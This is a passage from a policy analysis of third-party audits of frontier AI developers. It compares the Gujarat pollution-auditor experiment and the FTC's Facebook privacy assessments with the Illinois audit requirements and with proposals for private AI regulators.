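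Legislators would also have to avoid copying *Gwaltney*. A developer that released a model without the required testing could argue that its violation was wholly in the past, even while people were still using the model. Congress changed the Clean Air Act in 1990 to let citizens sue over repeated past violations, but an AI law would need to cover single violations too.

A woman who has stopped swimming downstream of a paper mill because of its illegal discharges can show a federal court that the violation affects her, but few people could show that they are affected when a developer fails to monitor agents running on its own servers. A state that wanted outsiders to enforce the monitoring duty would therefore probably have to let them sue in its own courts.

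## Auditors paid by the companies they check

A state that lacks engineers can require a developer to hire an auditor that has them. The auditor sees internal records that outsiders can't demand, and the state doesn't need a bigger budget. But the developer becomes the auditor's customer and can switch to a different auditor. New York City's hiring law already works this way, and Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028. An experiment with polluting factories in India provides the best evidence of how much this arrangement distorts auditors' reports.

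### The factories of Gujarat

The pollution control board of Gujarat, a state in western India, regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were failing and ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the board a report.

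The board certified auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these strict rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

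The researchers worked with the board on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
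4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants with ordinary audits. For soot and dust from boilers, the plants' own auditors had reported 93 per cent of readings within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41 per cent within it. Readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit show compliance without looking suspiciously good, and nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'.

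Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

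About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution was also lower, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because only the dirtiest plants had reason to expect a serious penalty if an auditor reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when they found one above ten times the limit.

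The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose abruptly when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. If the trial had run longer, auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges.

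The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a second experiment with the board at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. They attribute this to officials already knowing roughly where to look. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the ones officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the researchers' simulations, an inspection that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

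Random choice therefore helped in one experiment but wasted effort in the other. Assigning auditors at random stops companies from choosing a lenient one, and rechecking their work at random keeps them from guessing which reports are safe to fake. But a regulator deciding which company to investigate should use its existing suspicions. Even so, the 2018 study found that officials had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so honest audits could also help them choose where to inspect.

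### Facebook's clean reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long relied on outside assessors to enforce its privacy settlements. A 2011 settlement required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy practices every two years. According to the Daily Herald, the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". During part of that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was collecting Facebook users' data. The privacy group EPIC, which obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, dates the collection to 2014–2016 in its *FOIA Cases* and puts the number of users affected at 87 million. Facebook learned of the problem in late 2015, but MIT Technology Review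 noted that it was unclear whether anyone had told PwC. Either PwC depended on its client to disclose the most important event of the period and was not told, or it was told and still gave Facebook a clean report.

PwC gave one early warning. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, PwC's first report, in 2013, noted that Facebook had shown little evidence of checking what phone makers and other device manufacturers said when they applied for access to Facebook's data. PwC cleared the company anyway, as it did in its next two reports. A warning like this helps only if the agency has a few people with the expertise to read past the conclusion and the time to follow up.

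William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told reporters that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and changed the rules for the assessor of its privacy programme (FTC, 2019). The assessor must gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order. The FTC said a false certification would expose them to personal civil and criminal penalties.

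The consulting firm Protiviti, which carried out the first assessment under the new order, found significant "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's response (Swift, 2021), but also recognised the company's commitment to rebuilding its privacy programme. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes new procedures Facebook had introduced to get consent before face recognition and to avoid using phone numbers that people gave for security to target advertising.

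The contrast with PwC's three clean reports fits the Gujarat result but is much weaker evidence. It involves one company, and Protiviti started work after a scandal, when another clean report would have attracted suspicion. The FTC also stopped short of assigning assessors at random or paying them from a central fund.

### What Illinois will require

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, as does the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. A company that qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

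The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* offers some protection against conflicts of interest. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result, and requires the auditor to describe its conflicts of interest in the report. But the auditor still wants the developer to hire it again next year, and the act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

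| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | The Gujarat trial | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Who can audit | Firms certified by the board | Firms certified by the board | Any firm with "demonstrated competence" |
| Repeat checks | None | A random fifth of readings | None required |
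| Cost to the auditor of a false report | Possible loss of its certificate | Lower pay from the second year, and possible loss of its certificate | No penalty in the act |

On most of these points, Illinois's system is closer to the one that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. It is weaker in some respects, since Gujarat certified auditors and could ban them.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, an honest critical report costs the auditor $3 million on average. If the state had a second team repeat a random fifth of all audits, and an auditor caught giving a false report lost $20 million of future business, a false report would cost $4 million on average, which is more than the $3 million lost by reporting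 honestly.

Concern for their reputations might give auditors some reason to be strict even without state intervention. An auditor known for leniency is less useful to a developer that wants to reassure customers or insurers, and a scandal could destroy a firm with only a few clients. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when a few firms dominate the market. But they point out that this has not kept reporting reliable in the United States, citing problems with credit ratings before the financial crisis.

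### What the auditor checks and who reads the result

The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks, published reports and truthful statements about risk. It doesn't cover the section on reporting critical safety incidents, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

An auditor has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's framework is good enough. A developer that promises very little testing passes if it does what it promised. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but makes the same distinction and calls the requirement "relatively modest". It also warns that auditors cannot meaningfully check promises such as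 "we may also solicit external expert input".

Audits could even encourage vague wording, since they make broken promises more likely to be discovered. An auditor could counteract this by listing every clause it found too vague to test. The act calls for recommendations only where the developer has deviated from its duties, but it does not prevent an auditor from adding such a list.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. California's attorney general has much less access under SB 53. But the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Some restrictions are sensible, because notes on a company's weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, but they also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

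Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. If the most serious finding concerns a security flaw, the developer may be able to redact it as a cybersecurity risk, and the attorney general would probably need a subpoena to read it. The official who can bring a case under the act may therefore not see evidence that someone with technical knowledge has seen.

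A developer that doesn't get an audit faces the act's ordinary penalty, at most $1 million for a first violation. If a thorough audit cost $10 million, refusing it might be cheaper. But the refusal would be conspicuous, and a large developer has customers to reassure. Hiring an undemanding auditor would cost less than a thorough audit and be less embarrassing than refusing one.

### Auditing without agreed standards

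Technology trade groups objected that nobody yet knows how to do these audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois senators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certification or clear rules (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The trade group NetChoice (2026) called the requirement an impossible burden. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

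Legislators responded with amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the report and the protection of confidential information. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The companies facing the audits were less worried than the trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The two companies may have supported it because they want outside checks, because they expect to pass the audits, or both.

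Supporters reply that the delay gives auditors time to develop methods, and that a legal requirement will create demand for them. The NYU centre also argues that the audit compares a company's conduct with its own promises, so auditors don't have to resolve experts' disagreement about how to judge a model's safety.

That reply is convincing for precise promises. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor 99 per cent of its AI agents' working sessions, and an auditor takes a random sample of 300 sessions from the logs. If the company has kept its promise, about three of them should be unmonitored. If it monitors only 95 per cent, there should be about 15. The auditor can tell these results apart without a theory of AI safety, but it needs complete logs and the freedom to choose the sample itself. The FTC had to write that freedom into Facebook's order in 2019. The act requires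 only that audits follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

TechNet's objection about the lack of standards is stronger where a framework calls for judgment, for example by promising safeguards "appropriate" to a model's capabilities. Two honest auditors could disagree, and a developer could hire whichever one agreed with it, so the lack of standards is partly a reason to change who hires the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors invented readings even though the standards were precise to the milligram.

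CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter from another trade group, urged Illinois to study the matter first, as Virginia is doing. A 2026 Virginia law requires the state's technology department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist, whether the state could license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and whether any agency could oversee them. These are good questions, and an answer to the last would have been useful to Illinois. But methods for frontier audits are unlikely to mature if nobody has to carry one out, and Illinois allows almost eighteen months between signature and the first audits.

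The NYU centre suggests that the Illinois emergency agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The guidance could, for example, set minimum sample sizes and recommend that auditors interview staff without a manager present. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. A trial could lead a developer to fix real problems early, but it would also show the developer which auditors were easiest to satisfy.

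### The clause California dropped

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during later negotiations, which the NYU centre says industry heavily influenced.

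The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without audits, enforcement in California has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

An auditor might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by asking OpenAI before the release what its ambiguous sentence required. It might also have noticed the lack of continuous monitoring that California now alleges. But a yearly audit could easily have come too late, because developers release models every few months and the July intrusion happened during testing, between releases. The dropped clause would not have applied until 2030 anyway.

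### Private regulators and a shield from lawsuits

Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance, a government agency would license private organisations to set safety standards for frontier developers and check that developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that earned a certificate would be protected from suits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The agency would oversee the private organisations and could withdraw the licence of any that neglected its job.

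The proposal deals with several problems that legislatures face. A private regulator can pay engineers more than a state can and rewrite a testing standard in weeks. It could also judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois auditors don't have to do. The government would need to supervise a few organisations instead of following every model.

In the Gujarat experiment, however, auditors already needed a certificate from the board, and the threat of losing it did not keep them honest while plants could choose among them. Private regulators competing for developers' business would face the same temptation to please their clients, and the shield would strengthen it by making the certificates they issue much more valuable.

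Suppose a developer expects suits over misuse to cost it $100 million a year. A strict private regulator requires safeguards that cost $80 million a year, and a lenient one requires safeguards that cost $10 million. Certification by either one protects the developer from the suits, so it saves $70 million a year by choosing the lenient regulator. But if the government withdraws that regulator's licence, the developer is exposed to suits again. The chance of that would have to exceed 70 per cent a year before the strict regulator became cheaper.

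The shield can also remove a reason for caution. If the strict safeguards would prevent enough misuse to cut the cost of suits from $100 million to $10 million, the developer would gain from adopting them even without a regulator. Once a lenient certificate has blocked the suits, the safeguards only add expense. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant with a clean audit was still liable for its pollution, and the plants with the most to fear from the board were the ones that cleaned up.

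Ball could answer that suits over misuse are slow, uncertain and hard to win, so the public gives up little by blocking them. That is plausible today, but it also makes protection from those suits a weak reward, because developers will accept costly oversight in exchange for it only if they fear being sued.

A legislature could keep the licensed private bodies but have the state assign one to each developer. Assignments could last three years, since learning how a frontier company works takes longer than sampling a factory's emissions. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so it could collect money for a central audit fund the same way. The state would have to amend the act, which requires developers to retain their own auditors, and hire or borrow enough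 specialists to repeat some of the auditors' checks.

Repeat checks would be harder with AI developers than in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same pollutant in the same place within a couple of weeks. A developer may have replaced the model by then. Logs, test records and access lists are easier to check twice, if the developer has to keep them and the second team can see them. A legislature that still wanted to reward certification could offer less than immunity, such as a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut with evidence that the audit was wrong.
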